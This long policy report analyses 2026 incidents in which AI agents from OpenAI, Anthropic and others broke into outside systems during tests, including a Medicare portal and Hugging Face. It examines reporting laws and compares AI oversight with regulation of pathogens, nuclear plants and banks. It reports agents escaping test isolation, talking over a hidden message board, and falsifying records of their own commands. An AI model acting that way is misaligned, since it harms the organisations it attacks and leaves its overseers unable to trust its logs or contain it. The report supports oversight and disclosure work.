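The evidence for the Google case is thin. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (2026), a Ukrainian article about the Medicare breach, mentions that a Gemini model got into three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in May. The article calls this the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's earliest breach happened in April and became public at a different time.

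Only the last case involved a model that employees were using for their work. OpenAI wrote that it had paused access to the long-horizon model because the model failed in ways OpenAI's existing tests did not capture. The post does not say when the pause began, so an official couldn't tell from it how long staff had used the model before anyone saw a problem.

The other three cases have enough dates to calculate delays. The last two rows below apply New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day one as if both had been in force and had covered the incident.

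| | Medicare | Hugging Face | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days from event to discovery | 54 | 9 | 85–114 |
| Days from discovery to disclosure | 43 | 1 (by OpenAI) | 6 |
| 72-hour deadline | 15 August | 23 July | 27 July |
| 15-day deadline | 27 August | 4 August | 8 August |

OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach two weeks after the later of these deadlines. Even if it had met the 72-hour deadline, officials would have heard 57 days after the event, because most of the delay came before OpenAI noticed the breach. Anthropic's breaches went unnoticed for even longer. A deadline that runs from discovery can't shorten the time before a company notices a breach, and it may never begin if the company doesn't check its old records.

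### How the Medicare news reached the government

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs this case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament on 23 November. While researching medical spending, the agent got into a statistics portal and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.

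OpenAI attributed the four-week gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. That would be a decent reason to delay a full report, but a short warning that the server had a weakness didn't need a month's work. Services Australia confirmed the weakness within five days of the email. It took the portal offline on 15 September, 88 days after the breach, and until then anyone else who found the weakness could have used it.

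The news then spread slowly through the government. Staff at Services Australia first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, when they checked the inbox. They told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, on 15 September, and a minister's advisers two days later. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear until 19 September. That afternoon, a minister's representative had suggested informing the institute after the weekend, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

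Officials rated the incident "low" in impact. That was a fair judgement of the harm, since OpenAI had found no sign that the agent had seen patient records. But the rating didn't reflect that an internal agent lacking the usual safeguards had broken into a government server without being told to. A preparedness agency would want to know that even if the files were worthless.

The government also had some control over when the public found out. The head of information security at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September at a press conference in New York (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). The portal had been offline for nine days by then.

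### Warnings before the break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company didn't yet know whose agents they were, but it had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report in which people familiar with the investigation said that OpenAI noticed its agents' activity only after someone had notified the FBI.

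OpenAI's account is consistent with this. In its 26 August technical report, OpenAI describes contacting Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer, to ask whether the intruders had affected OpenAI's data. It connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, after an internal alert on 19 July. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) published its first statement and called the incident "unprecedented".

Whether that was a delay of one day depends on which event counts as discovery. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through a channel it wasn't supposed to use, and agents reaching the internet against the rules. The longer technical report also describes an alert on 27 June that the post's timeline omits. Responders traced that alert to a cybersecurity test and found the agents' message board,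 but on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop.

On 5 July, after the agents had caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident and took the affected service offline. It resumed cybersecurity tests two days later. The leaders in charge of the July response did not know the message board existed, although responders had identified it eight days earlier.

A reporting law would have to settle whose knowledge counts as the company's. If the responders' knowledge counted, a 72-hour deadline would have started on 27 June and required a report by 30 June, eleven days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If the deadline had started only when OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, the report would have been due ten days after the attack ended. An official who received the June report could at least have asked why the test was still running.

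OpenAI probably would not have filed a report in June, because on-call staff who saw no need to stop a test were unlikely to think of telling a government about it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

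Hugging Face and OpenAI give different dates for the attack. Hugging Face dates the hacking to 9–13 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*, while OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11–13 July. They may be counting from different steps of the attack.

### What other companies found when they looked

OpenAI's statement on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. In the worst, a model reached several hundred rows of a real company's data.

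Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the first day of the review, told the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach by then had not noticed the breaches. Anthropic's account mentions notifying the victims and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment, but not any government.

Anthropic responded much faster than OpenAI did to the Medicare breach, even though Anthropic also had facts to check. But Anthropic might not have looked when it did if OpenAI hadn't published, and OpenAI connected the July attack to its agents partly because Hugging Face had caught it. OpenAI later found the Medicare breach in a review it also began after the Hugging Face attack.

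KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* warned in July that Google DeepMind, Meta and others could have had similar events without disclosing them. Meta disclosed such an event within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### Whether the law required a report

Only California's incident rules were in force in the United States during these events. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) considers whether the Hugging Face attack was a "critical safety incident", which California, New York and Illinois all define the same way. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm and clearly didn't apply. The only remaining category, deception by a model, excludes certain tests and requires an increase in catastrophic risk.

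Arnold and Llerena found each part of that definition uncertain. The agents had bypassed their restrictions, but nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide this. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke deception, so the exclusion for tests probably didn't apply. KQED's statement that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation is therefore too strong. The increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest part to satisfy, because the attack had injured nobody and done limited financial damage.

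Jonathan Snow, deputy director for homeland security at California's emergency office, told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports.

Sixteen days later, METR published its review with Redwood Research. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents falsified some records of their own actions. METR described this as small-scale, but the finding makes the argument for deception much stronger than it was in July. The attack would probably still not have met the test of catastrophic risk.

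These dates support Arnold and Llerena's main complaint about the law. A company has to establish several disputed facts before it must report, although the report is supposed to help officials establish those facts. When Snow judged the attack, the best independent evidence of deception was not yet public.

The other cases fit the definition even less well. The Medicare breach injured nobody, and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI. If the law had applied, the report would have gone to an office in Sacramento rather than to the Australian government, and Australia had no mandatory reporting scheme for such incidents. Anthropic's models had been wrongly told that they had no internet access, and Anthropic found no deliberate attempt to escape the test environment. Too little is known about Google's case or OpenAI's paused model to judge either.

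A developer may still have chosen to file a report. Outsiders can't check, because California exempts incident reports from public records requests (the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces the clause). At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

Arnold and Llerena want governments to hear about unexpected behaviour and failed safeguards before anyone suffers harm. They accept slower reports for events like the Hugging Face attack, so that staff can deal with the incident first. If necessary, staff can send a brief notice in the meantime. The Medicare case suggests that this notice should always come first when an agent has found a vulnerability in someone else's system, because the owner needs to fix it.

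### Which questions would have helped beforehand

If an official had sent OpenAI and Anthropic a list of questions in the spring, their answers to some of the most obvious ones would have been honest but misleading.

The number of agents running at once would have been more informative than the number of employees with access. OpenAI says that only a small number of its staff used the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and an official who asked who had access would have found that reassuring. But METR counted more than 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

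The official would also have got a wrong answer by asking which outside systems the agents could reach. Anthropic would have answered "none" for its cyber tests and believed it, but a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the machines connected to the internet. OpenAI also believed that its tests were isolated. The official would have had to ask how and when each company had checked the isolation. Anthropic now says that checking every route to the internet before the tests began and monitoring the logs in real time would have exposed the problem sooner.

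The most useful question for governments to ask would have been whether monitoring covered training and tests as well as the work of employees and customers. OpenAI argues in its technical report that the safeguards it uses in its products would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe, but it hadn't applied them to the test. If OpenAI had answered honestly in June, it would have said that an unreleased model, trained to be highly persistent, was practising cyberattacks without those safeguards. That would have been a good reason to ask for a pause, or at least for someone to watch the test.

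At a hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had since begun monitoring models in real time during tests, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He said this had allowed OpenAI to tell the government of New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours, whereas the federal government had waited 83 days to hear about the Medicare breach. This is only one case, and public anger had given OpenAI a strong reason to hurry. Unlike reporting deadlines, though, real-time monitoring also addresses the long delay before discovery.

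It would also have helped officials to ask what happens after an alert and who decides whether to stop a test. The events of 27 June show that on-call staff at OpenAI could recommend letting a test continue without the company's leaders learning what the agents were doing. An official who had known this beforehand might have asked for a rule sending certain alerts straight to someone senior.

Test results from before staff got access to the long-horizon model would not have helped an official, because those tests missed the failures. The official would have had to ask the company later whether it had paused any model since its last report, and why.

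No question would have revealed the software flaw that let OpenAI's agents out in July, because neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about it. No one could have predicted that an agent researching medical spending would break into a particular statistics portal. At most, an agency could have warned the operators of government websites in general that unsupervised agents might probe their sites, and that warning would probably have received less attention than a notice about a specific server.

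### What the inquiries have made public

The Australian inquiry has produced the most information. On 6 October, Kwon apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and had now learned to give notice even with partial information. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed with a suggestion that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI hadn't reported it. By then, the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents had done things nobody intended.

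Kwon's answer is strong evidence that governments can't rely on victims to detect these breaches. It also means the Australian government learned of this one because OpenAI chose to report it, though late. OpenAI told the committee it would welcome mandatory reporting, which the government is considering.

The documents tabled on 23 November show more about the government's delays than about OpenAI's. Information Age's timeline has no entry between 12 August and 10 September, so the public still can't tell who at OpenAI knew about the breach during those four weeks, or whether anyone argued for telling Australia sooner.

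American inquiries have met more resistance. Members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI to provide internal incident logs by 24 August but received only some of them, on 31 August, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). On 9 September, Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs the Senate's subcommittee on disaster management, sent the company 16 questions. He asked why it had continued testing after it saw signs of trouble, and requested a list of every incident since the company's founding in which its agents had compromised test environments or outside systems. He also wanted records of the company's policies and procedures, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*.

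OpenAI's answers were due on 1 October, but neither Hawley nor the company appears to have published them. His colleague Chris Van Hollen asked for federal cybersecurity agencies to have immediate access to the information they needed to assess OpenAI's models, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). That access might be more useful in an emergency than the answers Hawley requested.

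The METR and Redwood reviewers could not answer Hawley's main question either. They spent six days at OpenAI and agreed, at the company's request, not to examine how well it had investigated or responded. They therefore reported in detail on what the agents did, but not on when OpenAI knew about it. Most of what the public knows about when OpenAI knew comes from the company's own technical report.

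California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is also investigating the Hugging Face attack, and the Federal Trade Commission has an inquiry into AI developers. Neither seems to have published findings. Australia's parliament got further partly because its own government held the emails, while American legislators mostly want records that only OpenAI has.

### What the known cases leave out

The known cases can't show how often such incidents happen. Anthropic found six problem runs among the 141,006 it first reviewed, or about one in 23,500. But those runs were cybersecurity tests in which the model could have reached the internet, so the rate can't be applied to agents that write code for employees. OpenAI has reported how many organisations it has informed, which can't be compared with a number of runs. OpenAI's number may also be higher partly because it searched harder.

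Searching for past incidents is expensive. Shortly before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data. A smaller company might not be able to afford this, and a company that skipped the search would look safer. OpenAI's review goes back only to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

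Companies are also not always the first to find or announce an incident. Mission Local describes a September Reuters report that linked OpenAI's agents to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which they hijacked a German website. Outsiders can't tell how many other incidents companies have recorded but not made public.

None of the five cases involved an employee who misused a model, a thief who copied its weights, or a model that pursued a hidden goal for months. This is only weak evidence that such things didn't happen. An agent that floods a server or attacks a company with a good security team is fairly easy to notice, while an employee who asks a helpful-only model for something dangerous may leave only an ordinary-looking log entry.

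The searches also tend to find more of what the companies already know about. OpenAI used what it learned from the Hugging Face attack to make its monitor better at recognising the same kinds of behaviour in old records. That probably helped it find similar incidents, but the same search could miss a different kind of failure. Some of the records investigators rely on may also be wrong, because agents in the July attack had learned to make it look as though they had run different commands.

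## How governments see inside private work with other hazards

When AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, officials learned about it afterwards, mostly from the developers or the victims. In several other industries, governments learn about dangerous work before there is a product to sell, and sometimes when there will never be one. Stix and colleagues reviewed seven such fields and concentrated on dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and new pesticides, which they considered most like advanced AI because the harm can spread quickly, widely and irreversibly. That makes pathogens worth studying, but nuclear plants and banks better show how officials can follow continuous work.

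| What US officials learn | Dangerous pathogens | Nuclear plants | Banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | The name of everyone who could get hold of an agent | Who is licensed to run the controls | Owners and top managers, less about other staff |
| **Uses** | Approved agents, rooms and lines of research | Operating limits and daily operation | Lending, trading and other business in detail |
| **Oversight** | Written plans and inspection results | What inspectors see each day | Controls, audits and board decisions |
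| **Consequences of failure** | Response plans for theft or release | Accident analyses and emergency plans | Plans for winding up the largest banks |
| **How they check** | Periodic and surprise inspections | Inspectors based at the plant | Examiners, all year at the largest banks |
| **Main costs** | Delay and paperwork | Fees and long reviews | Fees, staff time and secrecy |

### Pathogens: approval for the room, the work and the person

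The American rules cover "select agents", a set of listed pathogens and toxins that includes anthrax bacteria, smallpox virus and ricin. Federal regulations, as published on the government's eCFR website, require a laboratory to have a certificate before it can possess, use or transfer one. The certificate lasts up to three years and covers one location, named agents and specific activities. The laboratory must apply again and wait for approval before it adds a room or starts a new line of research.

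The government also approves each person with access, after the FBI has checked records for legal bars such as a serious criminal conviction. The rules count people as having access if they could get hold of an agent, even if they never have. For the most dangerous agents, the laboratory must also judge whether each person is suitable and keep monitoring them. Anyone who works unescorted with smallpox virus needs a Top Secret clearance.

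Laboratories keep an inventory of each agent in long-term storage, with a record of who moved it, when and for what purpose. Officials can arrive unannounced and copy any of these records. If an agent goes missing, the laboratory must report it immediately, even if someone later finds it and nobody is hurt. California's rule on stolen model weights requires a report only if someone has been hurt.

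Each laboratory also needs a response plan listing who is in charge and how to reach them at home and at work. The laboratory must hold a drill at least once a year.

The Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run together, publishes figures on its oversight. At the end of 2024, it had 230 registered institutions and 8,902 approved people. It carried out 196 inspections that year and received nine reports of losses, 273 of releases and none of theft. A "release" includes a worker's exposure, such as a needlestick. None of the releases made anyone ill. Poor record keeping caused eight of the nine losses.

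The FBI's check is an electronic search of records, so it can find past convictions but can't detect whether someone holds a grudge. In 2024, it led the program to bar 18 people, seven of them because they were in the country unlawfully.

Registration also does not cover many of the places where people come into contact with these organisms. Unregistered laboratories submitted 190 of the 273 release reports and accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment. Many of these laboratories probably found a dangerous organism unexpectedly in a patient's sample. Officials learned of these cases because unregistered laboratories must also report releases.

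The program's burdens are mostly delay and paperwork. In 2024, it approved 960 changes to registrations, 551 of which altered the description of existing work. One application it approved that year dated from 2019, although the applicant may have caused some of the delay. The number of registered institutions has generally fallen since 2015. The three that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed to work with select agents, but the figures can't show how many other institutions never applied because of the burden.

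### Nuclear plants: an inspector with an office on site

A company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to run a commercial reactor in the United States. To get one, it must analyse what could go wrong, propose operating limits for the plant, and have emergency plans for the area within about ten miles. Officials therefore know a good deal about the consequences of a failure before anyone loads fuel. Once the plant is running, the operator must notify the NRC within an hour of declaring an emergency.

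A licence describes how the company should run the plant, so the NRC also stations resident inspectors there to see how the company runs it in practice. The NRC started this programme in 1978, a year before the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Six weeks after the accident, Davis (1979) asked the commissioners to require plants to give resident inspectors an office and to let NRC inspectors in immediately (*Amendments to 10 CFR 50 and 70*).

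The current rule gives nuclear plant inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", as reproduced in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.50.70 Inspections*. They still have to follow the plant's security and radiation procedures. Employees may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. In an NRC article reposted by Kearney (2017), Paul Cataldo, the senior resident inspector at Seabrook Station in New Hampshire, described his method as "trust but verify". He could see any document or equipment, and talk to anyone on site, without asking permission.

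This right lets an inspector compare a maintenance record with the pump it describes, or ask the night shift why an alarm went off. Though broad, the right still needed interpretation. In 1980, NRC lawyers advised that plants could require escorts for visiting inspectors in some sensitive areas but had to let them go everywhere else alone.

Operators also change their plants, and the NRC doesn't approve every change in advance. The operator first assesses a proposed change in writing against set criteria, including whether it would more than minimally increase how often accidents happen. If the change meets any of the criteria, the operator needs NRC approval. Otherwise the operator can go ahead, and inspectors can later read the assessment to check whether it was honest.

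The industry pays for most of this. In recent years, companies have paid the NRC roughly $5 million a year for each operating power reactor, plus hourly charges for reviews and inspections. Licensing a new plant also takes years, but an electricity company can plan for that because a reactor may run for decades.

### Banks: continuous supervision in confidence

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has long kept teams of examiners at the largest ones all year. By law, examiners can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. They don't check every loan, but they might take a sample, read the borrowers' accounts and judge whether the bank has rated the loans too generously. If it has, they have reason to doubt its other ratings.

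Bank examiners' findings belong to the government even when the bank has a copy, so the bank generally can't publish them without permission. Officials can't freely disclose them either. A bank can show examiners a lawyer's confidential memo about a weakness without having to give it to people suing the bank. Senior examiners generally have to wait a year before working for a bank they supervised.

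Rules like these would partly address AI developers' worry that evaluators will take their secrets to a competitor. They would also let a government read an unredacted risk report without forcing the company to publish it.

Large banks must file plans, often called living wills, that explain how they could be wound up in an orderly way if they failed. A bank must also notify its regulator of a serious computer security incident within 36 hours of determining that one has occurred.

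Banks pay for much of this supervision through fees, but its secrecy puts the public at a disadvantage. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed in March 2023, but its depositors couldn't see them. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that supervisors hadn't fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and hadn't done enough to make it fix the ones they had found. Better access to the bank's records would have helped supervisors understand its weaknesses, but not make the bank fix them.

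### Notice of new chemicals and pesticides

Chemical companies mostly have to notify the government at particular moments. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must tell the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days before it starts commercial production of a new chemical. A company also generally needs a permit before it runs field trials of an unapproved pesticide on more than ten acres. Officials therefore learn that a new chemical or pesticide is coming. Neither California's nor New York's AI law guarantees such notice for an internal model.

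However, the chemicals law exempts small quantities that a company makes only for research and development. That may be reasonable for a few grams in a laboratory, but a similar exemption for AI would cover much of the internal use that governments most want to know about.

### Live anthrax from a registered laboratory

A laboratory at Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, was registered to work with anthrax. According to the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015), the laboratory produced 86 batches of supposedly dead anthrax spores between 2004 and 2015 for researchers working on defences against biological weapons. It treated the spores with radiation, tested each batch for survivors and issued a "death certificate". On 22 May 2015, a private company told the CDC that it had found live spores in a shipment.

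The laboratory retested the 33 batches it still had, and 17 contained live spores. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, counts 575 live shipments to 194 laboratories and contractors. The Pentagon's review in July had found only 86 outside laboratories, according to CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors*. Officials monitored 21 people, according to Defense One's *You’re Safe-ish from Anthrax, For Now* (2015). The Army concluded that the shipments had posed no risk to public health.

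The July review found that staff appeared to have followed their procedures correctly, but that the procedures were flawed. The Army's December report was much harsher, describing a culture of complacency going back to at least 2008. It found that some staff had manipulated or carelessly produced documents, including death certificates, and that managers had played down earlier incidents in reports to their superiors. But the investigators couldn't show that any one person or institution was directly responsible, partly because scientists didn't fully understand how well spores survive radiation.

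Dead spores were exempt from registration, so the requirement didn't prevent the shipments. Recipients didn't have to register or vet their staff to handle dead spores. The system therefore relied on the laboratory correctly certifying that the spores were dead. The laboratory's tests couldn't prove that every spore was dead, because testing them all would have used up the batch.

Inspectors came only every two or three years. They read procedures and checked the condition of the building, but they didn't review how the laboratory produced the spores. Before announced inspections, laboratories prepared extensively and tended to cut back their work with select agents, so inspectors saw little of their routine work.

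The CDC suspended Dugway's registration for anthrax on 28 August, 98 days after the company's warning. It acted after Army investigators found contamination outside the laboratory's primary containment. The rules now require a laboratory to validate its method of killing an agent, and they require a signed certificate to accompany the material.

GAO auditors also found that some agencies could oversee their own laboratories, and Scientific American notes that the Department of Agriculture's inspection service did so at least three times in 2015. The auditors thought the program focused too much on theft and too little on mistakes, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. needs to improve oversight of labs handling dangerous pathogens*. Mistakes had caused the Dugway shipments. A government that watched AI developers only for spies could also overlook dangerous mistakes.

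### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Doctors knew what anthrax does long before regulators listed it, but AI developers often discover what a model can do only after employees have started using it. A government therefore can't write a complete list of dangerous models in advance. Officials can exempt a weakened strain from the pathogen rules, but the rules apply again if someone restores its ability to cause disease. A similar rule could cover an ordinary model that a developer fine-tuned to be dangerous. However, nobody has a test for a model's hidden goals that is as reliable as a test for a pathogen's virulence.

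Boundaries are harder to define for an internal AI system. A laboratory's certificate covers particular rooms, and a reactor stays where its owner built it. An internal AI system can change other systems, including its successors, so Kwon and Casper argue that no single checkpoint can capture the combined risk. Larkfield, the invented developer, made 6,000 changes to its training pipeline in a quarter. At that rate it would make 24,000 a year, 25 times the 960 changes the pathogen program approved for the whole country in 2024.

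Licensing each model would also be too slow if the review took as long as a reactor's. Anthropic finished three training runs between July and October 2026, so even a six-month review might end after employees had moved on to a newer model. The Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates work with pathogens, is much quicker. It says its final inspection reports took an average of 19 business days to issue in 2025. That would still have taken up more than half of the six weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

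AI models are also easy to copy. A stolen reactor part would be missing from an inventory, but someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the inventory still looks correct. Pathogens are more like AI in this respect, because a thief could take a drop from a vial and grow more. For AI, records of who opened the files and how much data left the network would be more useful than a count of copies.

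Expertise may be the most serious practical difference. The NRC gives its inspectors refresher training every three years on the type of reactor they oversee. An AI inspector's knowledge could be out of date within months, and the people who could update it mostly work for the developers, which pay far more than governments. Pathogen inspectors have had a milder form of this problem. According to Scientific American, the program once asked an expert in physical security to inspect a ventilation system.

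AI is easier to oversee in one respect, because there are only a handful of frontier developers, while the pathogen program has 230 institutions to inspect. If ten companies each had six resident inspectors, as many people as METR has embedded at Anthropic, the government would need 60.

### Which tools would still work

Of the methods used for other hazards, resident inspection transfers best to AI, because inspectors can follow continuous change. They would need access to logs, code and staff as well as the building, since much of a developer's computing takes place in data centres elsewhere. They would also have to work for an agency that could act on their findings. Otherwise, known problems could go unfixed, as many did at Silicon Valley Bank.

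Vetting would work for a small group. At Larkfield, between 60 and 94 people might be able to get an unrestricted model, and a government could feasibly check them all. The pathogen rules' broad definition of access, if applied to AI models, would help identify these people because it would include those who could get the weights but haven't. Anthropic once had about 50,000 contractors using its models, more than five times the number of people approved to handle select agents in the United States, and no government could usefully investigate all of them.

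Immediate reports of theft, named emergency contacts and yearly drills need hardly any adaptation. Banking's confidentiality rules could also carry over largely unchanged.

Prior approval might work for a few especially dangerous AI experiments. The pathogen rules require it for three kinds of experiment, including making certain agents resistant to drugs. The program received only two requests in 2024 and approved both. AI researchers would first have to agree on an equally short and clear list, which would probably be difficult.

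The nuclear approach to changes is more promising than having regulators approve each one. A developer would assess its own changes against fixed criteria and ask permission only for the serious ones. It would have an incentive to call changes minor, so inspectors would need to review a sample of those it didn't refer to them.

Because of what happened at Dugway, inspectors should also test things that a company has certified as harmless. In the spring of 2026, an inspector at Anthropic could have tried to open a web page on one of the machines that supposedly had no internet connection. That would have exposed the misunderstanding with Irregular in a few minutes. The same check wouldn't have caught the unknown software flaw that let OpenAI's agents out in July.

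## How a disclosure duty could be designed

An inspector can't check a model that the government has never heard of, so a duty to disclose internal models would have to come before most other tools. But such a duty could still produce many documents that give the government very little warning. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), which examines rules on disclosing training data, describes two gaps that also matter here. The first is between what legislators hope to achieve and what they make companies disclose, and the second is between what companies must disclose and the means of enforcing it. California's summaries of internal use have both problems, because the law doesn't specify what they must contain and gives officials no express power to check the logs behind them.

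### Who has to register

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. This approach suits internal deployment well because officials can find a company through its offices, staff and chip purchases even if they can't see its models. Once the company is on a register, they can ask about any model it uses.

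The law then has to define "large". A test based only on revenue would miss a company like Safe Superintelligence, which could build a very strong model without selling anything. Anthropic proposed a better test in June 2026. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the test would cover any developer of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. A company that spent $900 million a year on AI research and sold nothing would still be exempt. It would probably have less computing power than the leaders, but a more efficient training method could make up for that.

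The register should list models as well as companies. An entry could be as short as a codename, the date staff started using the model, and a phone number for someone who can shut it down.

Companies will object to the cost. Charnock and colleagues didn't estimate it, but they expect most of it to come at the start, when a developer has to inventory its internal models and set up a reporting process. Later reports should be fairly cheap because they can reuse system cards and test results. If a company hired ten people for this work at $500,000 each, the total would be $5 million. That is 1% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, or about as much as OpenAI said it was spending every ten days to search its old logs. More seriously, reports could take up the time of safety researchers, who are scarce. A law can limit this by requiring mainly numbers that the company's computers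 already record.

### What should trigger a report

Kwon and Casper suggest basing the duty on what a system does. A company would have to report a system if it relied on the system's work, gave it access to sensitive infrastructure, or ran it with fewer safeguards. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a related framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation, under which firms would disclose how they use AI to develop new models. Either approach should cover Larkfield's L-5, which writes training data and tests its own successor. But Larkfield itself would describe L-5's work, and it could call that work an experiment.

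A mechanical trigger is harder to avoid. Kwon and Casper's example is a limit on the total computing used to run an internal model. If the limit were a million chip-hours, Larkfield would have to report L-5 when it passed that figure, whatever the company called the work. But computing use doesn't track danger very closely. Ten people using a helpful-only version might never reach the limit, while an assistant that drafts emails for the sales team could pass it in a month.

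Legislators could also make dangerous capabilities the trigger for disclosure. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a bill of 25 June that would require developers to report the dangerous capabilities of their models. This would cover what officials fear most, but a company can't report a capability it hasn't tested for. Kwon and Casper warn that companies might train their models to pass the tests. METR and Anthropic have shown that experts can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

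Strauss, in *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, would replace capability thresholds with materiality, meaning effects on a firm's operations, customers and earnings that an investor would care about. Courts and company boards already understand this test. Strauss is also right that some events shouldn't wait for a scheduled report. But materiality is the wrong test for a preparedness agency because it depends on what matters to investors. They might be delighted that L-5 was doing the work of hundreds of engineers, and they would have little reason to care that 25 employees could use a version that never refuses.

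Delaney and colleagues tie disclosure to the safety case. A system is covered if it is riskier than anything the developer has released. It might be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or have been trained in an unusual way that makes hidden aims harder to rule out, as with a model that doesn't reason in a human language. The developer then submits a new safety case whenever the system's means, motive or opportunity to cause harm has increased since the last one.

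This test is well aimed, but it relies heavily on the judgement of the company that wants to use the model. Delaney and colleagues count a single new tool as a minor change that can wait for the next quarterly report. That is a reasonable scheduling rule for most tools, but not for one that lets L-5 start training runs. Their own question about opportunity ought to catch such a tool, but a busy company could easily classify it as a "single new tool" and never get to that question. As a useful safeguard, Charnock and colleagues would have developers report new kinds of privileged task even if they think the old safety case covers them. They concede that such changes may be frequent and that companies might rush the reports.

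The best trigger for the first notice is probably the day employees start using a new model for work, because that date doesn't depend on test results or on anyone's opinion of the risk. Researchers constantly try out unfinished versions, so the law would have to exclude use by the team that trains and tests the model, at least until they use it on the company's real code. After the first notice, a short list of changes could trigger an update. The list could reasonably include new permission for the model to start training runs or access outside networks, and wider access to its weights or to a helpful-only version.

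Kwon and Casper warn that a broad trigger could discourage useful experiments. That concern is serious if researchers have to wait for an answer, but much less so if they only have to send a one-page notice and carry on working.

### How quickly officials should hear

Fixed reporting dates are easy to enforce because anyone can see that a report is late. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this advantage but propose a report whenever there is a significant change or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

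Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced it. Suppose another model has a private period of the same length, starting on a random day, and the developer files a report every 90 days. A filing date falls inside the private period only if the period starts in the 42 days before that date:

chance = 42 ÷ 90 ≈ 47%

Slightly more than half the time, officials would hear nothing before the announcement. When a filing did fall inside the private period, it would give them 21 days of warning on average. Adding the 30 days that New York's current guidance gives companies to write the report would make early warning much less likely, because the quarter would have to end within the first 12 days of the private period for the report to arrive before the announcement.

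| Rule | Chance of hearing before the announcement | Warning if officials do hear |
|---|---|---|
| Report every 90 days, filed immediately | 47% | 21 days on average |
| Report every 90 days, filed 30 days later | 13% | 6 days on average |
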